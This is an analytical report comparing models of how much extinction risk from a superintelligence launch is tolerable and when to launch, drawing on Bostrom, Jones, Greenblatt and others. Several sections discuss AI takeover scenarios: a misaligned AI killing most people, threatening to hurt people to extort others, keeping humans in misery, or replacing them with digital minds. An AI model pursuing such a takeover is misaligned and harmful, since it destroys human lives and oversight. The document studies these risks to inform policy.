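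One reader of Greenblatt's post accepted the argument's structure but put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. The reader argued that an AI would care about humans themselves, rather than some distorted substitute, only if alignment work had gone very well, in which case there would probably have been no takeover. If we replace Greenblatt's 85% with 12%, the chance that a weak motive saves us from industrial expansion falls from about 70% to 10%. Soares agrees that even slight concern for humans is almost as hard to produce as full alignment.

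In an earlier comment on Soares's post, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, and he later lowered it to 20%. These estimates are rough guesses about the motives of systems that don't exist yet, so they are a poor basis for confidence in either survival or extinction.

Soares told Christiano that a small future for humans, perhaps in an alien zoo, was possible, but that it mattered little compared with what humanity could do with the rest of the universe. Another commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter thought that predicting almost certain death would mislead these people if the real concern was losing the cosmic future. Soares doubted that people would keep those priorities after reflection.

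### How much misalignment is tolerable?

Bostrom's limit of 97% applies to the chance of extinction. Bostrom adds that the tolerable chance of *misalignment* could be higher, "plausibly as high as 100%", because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. Footnote 22 of the paper cites Grace, Christiano and Greenblatt in support. To see what the claim requires, let *M* be the chance of misalignment, *s* the share of people who survive it and *L* the average number of years the survivors then live. Launching immediately raises life expectancy, compared with never launching, if

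$$1400\,(1-M) + M\,s\,L > 40$$

If misalignment is certain, the condition is *sL* > 40. If half of people survive, as Greenblatt estimates, the survivors would have to live for more than 80 years on average. They would easily do so if the AI gave them rejuvenation medicine. If it left them to age normally, they would not, and the highest tolerable chance of misalignment would be just under 99%. In an earlier comment, Greenblatt did not count it as killing if an AI let everyone live out a normal lifespan and then die, so survival in his sense doesn't guarantee any extra years.

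All these limits are so high that the estimates of deaths hardly affect a choice between launching now and never launching. The estimates matter more to a choice between launching now and launching later. Suppose that the chance of misalignment is 20% today and 10% after a ten-year wait, and that 620 million of the people alive now die during the wait. The table shows how many years of life a person alive now can expect.

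| If the AI is misaligned, it … | Launch now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| kills everyone | 1,120 | 1,172 |
| kills half and lets the rest age normally | 1,124 | 1,174 |
| kills half and gives the rest 1,400 years | 1,260 | 1,237 |
| gives everyone 1,400 years | 1,400 | 1,301 |

The existing-people view favours waiting in the first two cases and launching in the other two. If a misaligned AI would waste the future, the cosmic-stakes view favours waiting in all four cases, because waiting halves the chance of losing nearly all of the future's value. Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements about how many people would die should change what people do. That seems right for someone who cares mainly about the long-run future, but someone who counts only existing people may need to know how many would die before deciding when to launch.

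### Replacement by digital minds

In the second outcome, AIs kill every human and then build an enormous civilisation of happy digital minds. On the existing-people view, this is as bad as any other extinction, since eight billion people lose the rest of their lives and their successors' happiness does not compensate them. Necessitarianism and the asymmetry imply the same conclusion, because neither counts creating happy minds as a benefit that could offset the killing.

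The cosmic-stakes view may count the replacement of humans as a success. Greaves argues that, from an impartial point of view, our species' disappearance would not in itself be a catastrophe if our successors were also intelligent and sentient. Even AIs without feelings could preserve most of the future's value by creating large numbers of other beings with good lives. For someone who simply adds up welfare, replacement would be far better than human survival if there could be 10^46 digital lives but would never be more than 10^17 human ones. One can avoid that conclusion by accepting a rule against killing or by valuing humanity in itself, as in Mogensen's comparison with a cathedral. Neither reason is based on the number of future lives.

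Some prominent people in AI have been relaxed about replacement. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all and humans were not the final form of intelligent life. They also cite a report that Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that minds matter whatever they are made of, and they want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. Besides objecting to the killing of humans, they argue that an AI built in haste may not be conscious, and that even a conscious one would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds. They imagine an AI that fills galaxies with humanlike puppets performing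 elaborate dances, with nobody there to experience it.

The answer to Sutton's question therefore depends partly on facts. If there is a 10% chance that successors who killed us would have lives as good and as numerous as our descendants' would have been, the expected loss of future value is still 90%. That chance would have to be high to weaken the case for caution much. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in AI, so it is hard to see what would justify an estimate that high.

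To evaluate misalignment, someone who counts only existing people needs to know what share of them would survive and for how long, while someone who counts everyone, including those who don't exist yet, needs to know how much of the future's value would survive. An AI that kept us comfortable but left the galaxies empty would do well on the first measure and badly on the second, and one that killed us and created a flourishing civilisation would do the reverse.

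Copies of human minds complicate the distinction between survival and replacement. Greenblatt counts a person as alive if an AI destroys their body but runs a digital copy of their brain, provided the person agrees or would accept it on reflection. Keeping people only as copies might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, much less than keeping their bodies alive. Anyone who thinks a copy would be a different person should expect more deaths than Greenblatt does.

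### Fates worse than death

An AI could also keep people alive in misery. This is bad on the existing-people view because of what it does to them, and even worse on the cosmic-stakes view if the misery continues through later generations. Yet it counts as a success in a model that measures only survival. Bostrom's models adjust for quality of life, but they leave out these outcomes because they are built on the assumptions that life after a successful launch has positive quality and that failure means death.

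They can be added to the simple model. Let *g* be the chance of a good outcome and *w* the chance that people live for 1,400 years in a condition *k* times as bad as ordinary life is good. If everyone dies in all other cases, launching is better than never launching when

$$g - kw > \frac{40}{1400} \approx 0.029$$

If *w* is 5% and *k* is 1, the chance of a good outcome must be at least 8%, and the highest tolerable chance of extinction falls from 97% to 87%. If *k* is 10, the chance of a good outcome must be at least 53%, and the highest tolerable chance of extinction falls to 42%. Even a small chance of prolonged, intense suffering can lower the tolerable risk more than any of the estimates of deaths.

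Greenblatt thinks it unlikely that AIs would deliberately treat people this badly, but an AI could threaten to hurt people to extort others who care about them, or its training could leave it with strange preferences about humans. He also counts people as dead if an AI alters them without their consent in ways they would consider at least as bad as death. Counting them this way makes sense in an estimate of fatalities, but in a calculation of welfare it gives the worst cases a value of zero when they should be negative.

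If Christiano is right that AIs will probably have some preferences about people, then people are more likely to survive, but also more likely to survive in terrible conditions. An AI that cares about people in some distorted way may want them alive in a condition they would hate, whereas a completely indifferent AI has no reason to keep them alive in misery.

### Aligned AI in the hands of a few

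An obedient AI could still leave most people powerless if a small group used it to dominate everyone else. Greenblatt's estimates don't cover this case, because he defines takeover as the seizure of power by AIs that no human group controls. Bostrom doesn't model it either. He assumes that a successful launch brings long lives to people in general, and he leaves aside most questions about who gains.

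On the existing-people view, the harm from rule by a small group depends on how the rulers treat everyone else. Suppose half of all non-lethal launches end in such rule, and everyone else gets 40 more years at half the normal quality. This is worth 20 QALYs to an ordinary person, compared with 1,400 after a launch that benefits everyone. Yet the highest tolerable launch risk falls only from 97% to 94%, because the remaining chance of a very long life is still so valuable. On the cosmic-stakes view, permanent rule by a few could be an existential catastrophe, but only if the rulers prevented most of the good lives that would otherwise follow.

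One reply is that human rulers would probably be kinder than a misaligned AI. If keeping everyone alive takes less than a billionth of available resources, even a fairly selfish dictator might do it. But people who seize power can also be vindictive, and they may kill many opponents on the way. Another reply draws on Grace's point that if a future shaped by other people's values would be a disaster for you, your problem is more general than AI. That underrates what AI would change. Past dictators eventually died, and they depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey. A ruler with obedient machines and rejuvenation medicine might have neither limitation.

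Bostrom also warns that attempts to slow AI could make domination more likely. A pause that exempted national security, for example, could move development into military projects with less democratic oversight and raise the risk of a coup. This is a reason to avoid that kind of pause, but a fast launch is also risky, since a company or government that launched first could use its AI to seize power.

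## How much extinction risk longer lives could justify

Suppose a government must either launch superintelligence today or give it up forever. Waiting for a safer version is impossible. If death counts as zero, the highest launch risk the government should accept is

$$x^* = 1 - \frac{V_{\text{never}}}{V_{\text{success}}}$$

where $V_{\text{never}}$ is the value of the future without superintelligence and $V_{\text{success}}$ is its value after a launch that goes well. If success would make the future ten times as good, the cutoff is 90%. If success would make it only 2% better, the cutoff is about 2%. Bostrom and several economists have all used versions of this formula, and their answers run from 97% down to about 0.001%. Most of that range comes from disagreement about how much better life would be after a successful launch.

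### Where 97% comes from

Bostrom's simplest model measures value in years of life. Global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average living person 40 more years. He assumes that after a successful launch, rejuvenation medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In developed countries, about 0.05% to 0.08% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. At a constant 0.07%, the average remaining life is 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

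$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40, \quad \text{so} \quad x < 1 - \frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%$$

Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative. Most deaths at that age have external causes such as accidents, which superintelligence could also make rarer, and the figure leaves out exotic possibilities like uploaded minds with backup copies. But it holds only if nothing raises the death rate for more than a thousand years. This hardly affects the cutoff, which would be 90% even with an average of 400 years.

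The general version allows for changes in the quality of life. Let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the yearly mortality hazards before and after a successful launch, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is then better than never launching if

$$x < 1 - \frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}$$

| Average remaining life after success | Cutoff if quality stays the same | Cutoff if life is twice as good |
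|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |
| 400 years | 90% | 95% |
| 100 years | 60% | 80% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |
| 40 years | 0% | 50% |

Bostrom discusses lifespans of 1,400 and 60 years, and the other rows follow from his formula. In the 60-year case, medicine improves but ageing remains unsolved. The 97% figure therefore depends on superintelligence being able to stop ageing. If it can't, the tolerable risk falls to a third, unless life also gets much better.

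Life expectancy can also mislead because it is an average. At a launch risk of 60%, it rises from 40 years to 560, yet the most likely result is that everyone dies at once. The gamble looks good only because people live for so long in the other 40% of cases, which means that much of its value comes from years centuries away.

### Distant years and diminishing returns

Someone who cares less about distant years will accept less risk. Bostrom models this with a yearly discount rate $\rho$, which reflects only impatience because the mortality hazard $m$ already covers the chance of not being alive. A life expectancy of $1/m$ years is then worth $1/(m+\rho)$ years. At a discount rate of 3%, the 40 years that people have now are worth 18 and the 1,400 years are worth 33. Even immortality would be worth only slightly more than 33 years.

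| Yearly discount rate | Cutoff if quality stays the same | Cutoff if life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 99% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 80% |
| 3% | 44% | 72% |
| 5% | 32% | 66% |

Bostrom uses these discount rates to study when to launch. He does not give the now-or-never cutoffs for them, but they can be calculated from the same model. At 3%, discounting removes most of the benefit of a 1,400-year life, and the quality of life in the next few decades matters more than how long life lasts.

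Discounting also makes the timing of the benefits important. The economist Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that tasks AI cannot yet do are "weak links" that delay the large economic gains, while a powerful AI might be dangerous much sooner. Suppose rejuvenation arrives 20 years after the launch and people keep dying at today's rate until then. Without discounting, the cutoff falls only from 97% to 95%. At a 3% discount rate and equal quality, it falls from 44% to 21%.

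Someone might also think that extra years become less valuable the more of them one has. Few people, Bostrom notes, would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately. He represents this with the utility function

$$u(L) = \frac{L^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $L$ is the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years and a higher $\gamma$ means faster diminishing returns. Studies in health economics suggest values of $\gamma$ between 0.15 and 0.35, and Bostrom uses 0.26. A person with that value would risk a 40% chance of death, but no more, to double their remaining life. The 97% cutoff falls to 93%. With a 3% discount rate it is 35% at equal quality, and 61% if later life is twice as good.

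Those estimates may not apply to lives of many centuries, so suppose someone is far more cautious and would refuse even a 10% risk of death to double their remaining life. Under the same kind of utility function, and without discounting, this person should still accept a risk of up to 42% to have 1,400 years left instead of 40, because that increase amounts to more than five doublings. To refuse a 10% risk for the same gain, someone would have to think that 1,400 healthy years are at most 11% better than 40. That is a strong view, though a coherent one, especially for someone who discounts heavily or thinks one normal lifespan is enough.

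### Growth without longer lives

Economists have mostly asked how much risk faster growth could justify. The simpler of two models in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) assumes that AI raises consumption by 10% for each year it runs and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. To weigh the growth against the risk, Jones needs a dollar value for a year of life. US agencies value the life of a 40-year-old at around $10 million, or about $250,000 for each of perhaps 40 remaining years, which is six times what an average American consumes in a year. At that value, a 1% risk of extinction is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, so 10% growth is worth the risk, at least at first.

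As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption. Jones would stop when it is worth ten years of consumption, since a 1% risk then costs exactly as much as the growth brings. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which says how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

- With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Society should run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times as rich, and accept a 33% chance of extinction along the way.
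- With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. Society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is 4%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cost starts at 12% of consumption, and someone with an average American income should not start. Poorer people might still want to. With a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at two and a half years of their own consumption, and would start at any yearly risk below 4%. Someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years, and would refuse even a 1% risk.

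Jones's richer model has a one-off risk at launch, as Bostrom's does. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking for 10% growth, for an immediate jump to infinite consumption, and for each of these with the death rate halved.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
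|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 (logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

It seems odd that infinite wealth could justify a risk of only 7%. With a coefficient of 2, however, utility has a ceiling. If consumption today is 1 and a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the utility of a year is

$$u(c) = 7 - \frac{1}{c}$$

An average American's life rates 6 on a scale that cannot go above 7, so infinite wealth makes life at most a sixth better. That would justify an extinction risk of up to 14% if incomes otherwise stood still. But ordinary growth would take people much of the way to the ceiling anyway, which halves the cutoff to 7%. Jones (2025) explains in a set of slides that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, and that people who already live well need more years to enjoy their lives.

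Longer lives avoid this ceiling because each additional year brings its own utility. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, so halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% raises the discounted value of a life from 50 years to 67. That gain alone would justify a 25% risk of extinction, and even very fast growth adds only a few percentage points if risk aversion is 2 or 3. If the death rate fell to the level Bostrom assumes, longer lives alone would justify a risk of about 46%.

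Strong curvature therefore makes extra consumption nearly worthless to people who are already rich, but makes their years of life worth more relative to their consumption. Whether high risk aversion rules out gambling on AI depends on what the risk aversion is about. Risk aversion about consumption rules out gambling for wealth, but only risk aversion about the number of years lived, as in Bostrom's coin flip, can rule out gambling for longer lives.

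### How a cutoff can fall to 0.28%

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) tolerate much less risk. They assume growth of 1.75% a year without transformative AI and 30% with it, discount the future at 3%, and suppose that a misaligned AI kills everyone immediately. With logarithmic utility, the highest risk worth taking is 45%. It falls to 0.28% with their preferred risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, and to about 0.001% with a coefficient of 2.

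They also consider an AI that is certain to cause extinction eventually. With the coefficient of 1.5, they would accept such an AI if extinction came at least 196 years after it takes over. This is nearly the same result in another form, because at a 3% discount rate everything after year 196 makes up only 0.28% of the future's value.

The cutoffs with high risk aversion are so low mainly because Growiec and Prettner's utility function rates life today as already close to the best possible. In that function, life is worth nothing at a consumption of 1, which they describe as a minimum for subsistence. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. The 47,000 appears to be yearly consumption in dollars, which would mean that a person could survive on one dollar a year. With a coefficient of 2, life today then scores 0.99998 out of a possible 1, so no amount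 of growth can improve it noticeably. With a coefficient of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's paper.

If we keep their growth and discount rates but use Jones's value of six, the cutoff rises from 0.28% to about 16% for a coefficient of 1.5, and from 0.001% to about 8% for a coefficient of 2. Both new cutoffs are still low compared with Bostrom's figures, and lower than many AI researchers' estimates of the risk. The general conclusion that rich people shouldn't gamble their lives for more wealth still holds, but it no longer follows that they should refuse a risk of even half a percent.

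Their main calculation also leaves out longer individual lives. Suppose someone accepts their view that extra consumption is nearly worthless, but adds the fall in mortality that Bostrom assumes, keeping the 3% discount rate. Every year is then about equally good, so only the number of years matters, and the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk is 44%, the same as in Bostrom's discounted model. Whether AI can greatly extend life affects the cutoff far more than whether risk aversion is 1.5 or 2.

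Some people would accept much less risk than that. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson sets his "Faust parameter", the highest chance of existential catastrophe he would accept, at 2%. *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this with Jones's cutoffs, many of which are much higher. A 2% limit is about the cutoff for someone with a risk aversion of 3 who expects AI to bring growth but not longer lives. Someone who expects rejuvenation would need another reason to set the limit so low, and an obvious one is concern for humanity's survival.

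### A risk that everyone shares

Like Bostrom in footnote 21, Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people think the two are different, which could justify lower cutoffs.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, show that this equivalence can fail when people care about their descendants. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of dying from ordinary causes in a given year, and humanity has a 0.1% chance of going extinct. A selfish person discounts next year's welfare by about 1.1%, the sum of the two risks, and has no reason to care which of them is the cause of death. Someone who values the welfare of a whole family line, and whose family replaces each death with a birth, discounts by only 0.1%, because births make up for ordinary deaths but not for extinction.

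For this second person, longer lives are a poor reason to risk extinction. If people lived twice as long and had half as many children, the family would be no larger, but a failed launch would end it. On the existing-people view, this loss matters only as far as living people care about having descendants. That concern would lower the cutoff somewhat, but to bring it from 97% to 50%, an average person with 40 years left would have to value humanity's survival as much as another 1,320 years of their own life.

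### The same choice when the whole future counts

The cosmic-stakes view could justify some of these gambles. A failed launch destroys an enormous future, but giving up superintelligence might mean losing most of that future too. Let *f* be the share of the best realistic future that humanity could still have without superintelligence. If a successful launch secures the best realistic future, the highest tolerable risk is 1 − *f*.

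If humanity could do just as well without superintelligence, *f* is 1 and no risk is acceptable. If half the value would be lost, the cutoff is 50%. If people would otherwise stay on Earth, with 10^17 lives still to come, and success would lead to 10^46 lives, the larger estimate that Karnofsky cites, the cutoff is practically 100%. Someone with cosmic-stakes values can therefore accept more risk than Bostrom's 97%, or none at all, depending on what they expect from a world without superintelligence. Their limit applies to the risk of any existential catastrophe, which is broader than launch risk.

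Jones gets a similar split by lowering the discount rate. If AI brings infinite consumption but no longer lives, and risk aversion is above 1, the tolerable risk falls towards zero as the future counts for more. Ordinary growth would eventually make people nearly as well off, so AI would only get them there sooner. If AI also halves the death rate, the tolerable risk rises above 90% in one of his examples. This is because he holds the birth rate fixed, so longer lives mean a population that keeps growing faster.

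He also gives a simpler case. If the same number of people are born each year but live for 200 years instead of 100, twice as many are alive at any time, and a utilitarian who doesn't discount should accept a risk of up to 50%. This assumes that the population can double. If the Earth can support only ten billion people at once, longer lives mean fewer births, and the total number of years lived stays the same. A total utilitarian should then accept no risk for longer lives, unless a year in a long life is better than a year in a short one. The existing-people view gives a very different answer because it counts the years that living people gain and ignores the births that no longer happen.

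### When the risk can be reduced

Someone can accept a high risk and still be willing to give up a great deal to lower it, because the benefits that make a dangerous launch worthwhile also make safety more valuable. On Bostrom's undiscounted figures, cutting the launch risk by one percentage point gives each living person an average of 14 more years of life.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's GDP per person. His baseline case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's entire GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in this case is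 to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. If the risk is 0.5%, the figure is still 8.3%. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

These calculations exclude the value of future generations. Including it would raise the amounts, so both views support spending far more on safety, though they may differ on how much.

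The existing-people and cosmic-stakes views disagree when reducing the risk takes time. Suppose the launch risk is 50% today and would be 5% after 50 years of further safety work, with no other dangers in the meantime. If the only alternative were never to launch, the existing-people view would favour launching today, and so would the cosmic-stakes view if a world without superintelligence would lose most of the future. If the government can wait, the existing-people view still favours launching today, because a person now alive can expect 700 more years from an immediate launch but only about 410 from a launch in 50 years, which most people now alive would not live to see. The cosmic-stakes view favours waiting, because it raises the chance of securing the whole future from 50% to 95%.

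## Why delay is cheap when the whole future counts

Bostrom (2003) concluded in *Astronomical Waste* that people who count all future lives, as the cosmic-stakes view does, should care far more about whether a vast future happens than about when it starts. He reached this conclusion even though he estimated that a short delay would lose an enormous amount of value.

### What a second of delay costs

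The estimate starts from the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has about 10^13 stars. Bostrom supposes that the energy of one star could power 10^42 computer operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17. Each star could then support 10^25 digital minds, and the supercluster 10^38. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay in settling these stars means 10^38 fewer lives, or about 10^29 fewer for each second. For readers who doubt that minds can run on computers, Bostrom also calculates the loss with ten billion biological humans around each star, which is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

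Anything that brought space settlement forward by one second would add at least ten trillion lives. Few charities could do as much good, so this looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. The argument also works without a utilitarian theory of welfare. People who value friendship or knowledge can accept it, provided they think these goods add up across lives and matter just as much if they come later.

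But galaxies last for billions of years. If the settled stars would support life for one billion years, a ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom, who allows for a longer future, says "over 10 million". Even if a ten-year delay lowers the risk by only one in a million, the expected gain is 100 times the loss. Bostrom concluded that a standard utilitarian can simplify the goal of maximising expected welfare to minimising existential risk. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out that many writers now use Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction, although he coined it for the loss from delay.

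This comparison counts only the lost time and leaves out the risk of an existential catastrophe during the delay. If pandemics, wars and other dangers pose a background existential risk of 0.1% a year, each year of delay reduces the expected value of the future by a thousandth. That is a million times the loss from leaving the stars unused for a year. Reducing launch risk by one percentage point then justifies about ten years of delay, rather than ten million.

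### When to stop waiting

A simple model shows how long a wait these background dangers allow. Let $p_0$ be the launch risk today and $g$ the rate of safety progress, the fraction by which a year of further work lowers that risk. If $g$ is 10%, a launch risk of 20% falls to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. Bostrom's 2026 paper makes the same assumption and writes it in continuous form:

$$p(t) = p_0e^{-rt}, \qquad r = -\ln(1-g)$$

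Let $\mu$ be the background existential risk per year. Assume that a successful launch secures the future, that a failed one kills everyone, and that the years before the launch are too few to matter. The chance of a good outcome from launching after $t$ years is then the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds:

$$W(t) = e^{-\mu t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)$$

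At any moment, further waiting lowers the launch risk at a rate of $rp$. It also exposes humanity to the background risk $\mu$, but a background catastrophe only changes the result if the launch would have succeeded, so the cost is $\mu(1-p)$. Waiting pays as long as $rp$ is greater than $\mu(1-p)$. The best time to launch is therefore when the launch risk has fallen to

$$p^* = \frac{\mu}{\mu+r}$$

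which happens after

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0(\mu+r)}{\mu}$$

If the launch risk is already below $p^*$, the best policy is to launch immediately.

Binder published a model of this kind in 2021. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. "Safety" means the chance that a launch succeeds. If the launch risk falls from 20% to 18%, the chance of success rises from 80% to 82%, a proportional improvement of 2.5%. Binder's condition applies however safety improves over time, and it gives the formula for $p^*$ when the launch risk falls at a constant rate.

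### A 20% launch risk

Suppose the launch risk is 20% today. Some public estimates of the danger from AI are close to this, although they cover a broader range of catastrophes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes two of them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave 10–25% for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation.

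If safety work lowers the launch risk by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the best time to launch under the model is when the launch risk reaches 0.94%, after about 29 years. If the background risk is 0.01% a year, the threshold falls to 0.095%, which takes about 51 years to reach. These waits are this report's own calculations from the formula, not figures from Bostrom or Binder. On the existing-people view, Bostrom's model gives a wait of about eight months in the same case.

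The next table shows what waiting achieves when the background risk is 0.1% a year.

| Wait | Launch risk | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| 10 years | 7.0% | 99.0% | 92.1% |
| 29 years | 0.94% | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| 50 years | 0.10% | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| 100 years | almost 0% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

Three-quarters of the gain from waiting comes in the first ten years. Waiting too long is also a much smaller mistake than not waiting at all. Launching a century from now has better odds than launching today, and the wait would have to reach about 220 years before the two were equally good.

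The best wait depends heavily on two rates that nobody knows well:

| Background risk per year | Safety progress of 1% a year | 10% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 300 years | 51 years | 18 years |
| 0.1% | 79 years | 29 years | 12 years |
| 1% | launch now | 8 years | 6 years |

Natural dangers set a minimum for background risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the chance of a natural catastrophe ending humanity is below one in 870,000 a year. If these were the only other danger, the best wait with 10% safety progress would be at least 93 years. Ord's estimate of a one in six existential risk over the next century equals about 0.18% a year, but it includes the risk from AI, so the background risk should be lower.

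Some background risk may come from AI systems already in use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of operating existing models, which grows each month they run, from the danger of advancing to stronger ones. A pause in development stops only the danger of advancing.

Gan also points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the launch risk. In a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a lab that put all its computing power into safety research could halve that risk every 2.9 months. At that pace, the best wait with a 0.1% background risk would be little more than two years. Progress could also stall. At the 10% rate, researchers would bring the launch risk down from 20% to 5% in 13 years. If they then got stuck, waiting longer would only add background risk.

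### When the background is dangerous

The cosmic-stakes view favours an immediate launch if the background risk is high enough. With a launch risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the background risk would have to be above 2.6% a year, which means a 93% chance that something else ends humanity's prospects within a century. Few people are that pessimistic. But if safety progress is only 1% a year, a background risk of 0.25% a year, or about 22% a century, is enough. Someone who thinks safety research is nearly useless can therefore favour an immediate launch without believing that some other disaster is likely.

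In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) made a similar exception. He thought AI should probably arrive a little later than it would by default, but he said that someone who expected nanotechnology to cause extinction soon might want to "try the AI wildcard as soon as possible".

Governments may also accept more risk than the cosmic-stakes view allows, because they fear their own destruction. Suppose a government thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war that humanity would survive. If it puts that 1% into Binder's model, it will launch after eight years, at a launch risk of 8.7%. For humanity as a whole, which faces a background risk of 0.1%, the best launch risk is 0.94%.

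### When growth shortens the danger

Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that faster growth could end humanity's "time of perils" sooner by making people wealthier. As in Jones's models, richer people gain less from extra consumption, so they should be willing to spend more on safety. Faster growth would raise the risk at first but improve the chance of long-term survival.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that speed can help even without this change in spending. Suppose the yearly risk $\delta$ depends only on the level of technology $A$, and $\dot{A}$ is the speed of technological progress. The total risk humanity accumulates as technology advances is

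$$X = \int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}}\,dA$$

and the chance of surviving is $e^{-X}$. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves $X$. For example, if a stage with a yearly risk of 1% lasts 50 years, humanity has a 61% chance of getting through it. At twice the speed, the chance is 78%. Stopping at any level with a constant risk makes catastrophe certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. Life might be safer at first, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

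The Effective Altruism Forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that the argument fails if the danger peaks high enough. In this model, a high peak could be a reason to stop before reaching it. A society that stopped where the yearly risk was 0.001% could expect to last 100,000 years, which might be better than a crossing that would almost certainly kill everyone. But if humanity will have to cross the peak anyway, its height is no reason to go slowly, because going faster means less time at the highest risk.

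Superintelligence doesn't fit this model well, because much of its danger comes from the launch itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. If each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster when someone develops it, developing them all sooner doesn't change the total risk. If the chance falls as safety research advances, launching sooner raises the risk unless the research speeds up too.

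Their result for steady risks also holds only if everything that affects safety speeds up together. In one of their examples, protective measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. Someone who counts the whole future might therefore welcome general economic growth, which also pays for vaccines and safety research, but oppose a policy that only brings the launch forward.

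Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of the paper, conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. The amount of safety that wealth would add depends on politics. Thorstad objects that protection from existential risk benefits every country, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. He also criticised the 2020 model for treating consumption as the source of danger, when the worst risks probably come from technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. The 2024 model addresses the second criticism by making risk depend on technology, but its predictions about safety spending still depend on someone setting policy well.

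### When delay might last forever

The argument for waiting assumes that the launch eventually happens. Bostrom's 2026 paper warns that a pause could harden into a "permaban". *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that never developing advanced AI would be a loss on the scale of extinction. In its scenario, humanity gives up advanced AI and lives on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well as today, until a supervolcano or an asteroid kills everyone. Humanity would have achieved perhaps a billionth of what was possible.

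If that is right, even a modest chance of a permanent ban can cancel the benefits of waiting. In the example with a 20% launch risk, the best wait is 29 years, which raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 96%. That wait is worthwhile only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below 17%. With a 5% launch risk, the best wait is 16 years, and the chance that it becomes permanent must be below 2.6%. If each year of waiting instead carries a 1% risk of a permanent ban, that risk acts like additional background risk, and the best wait with a 20% launch risk falls from 29 years to seven.

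The essay's weakest premise is that humanity could not achieve a great future without advanced AI. People with 100,000 years to work on space travel and asteroid defence might manage both, or they might change their minds about the ban. But a very long ban could do almost as much damage as a permanent one. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving a thousand-year ban.

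### If the future is short anyway

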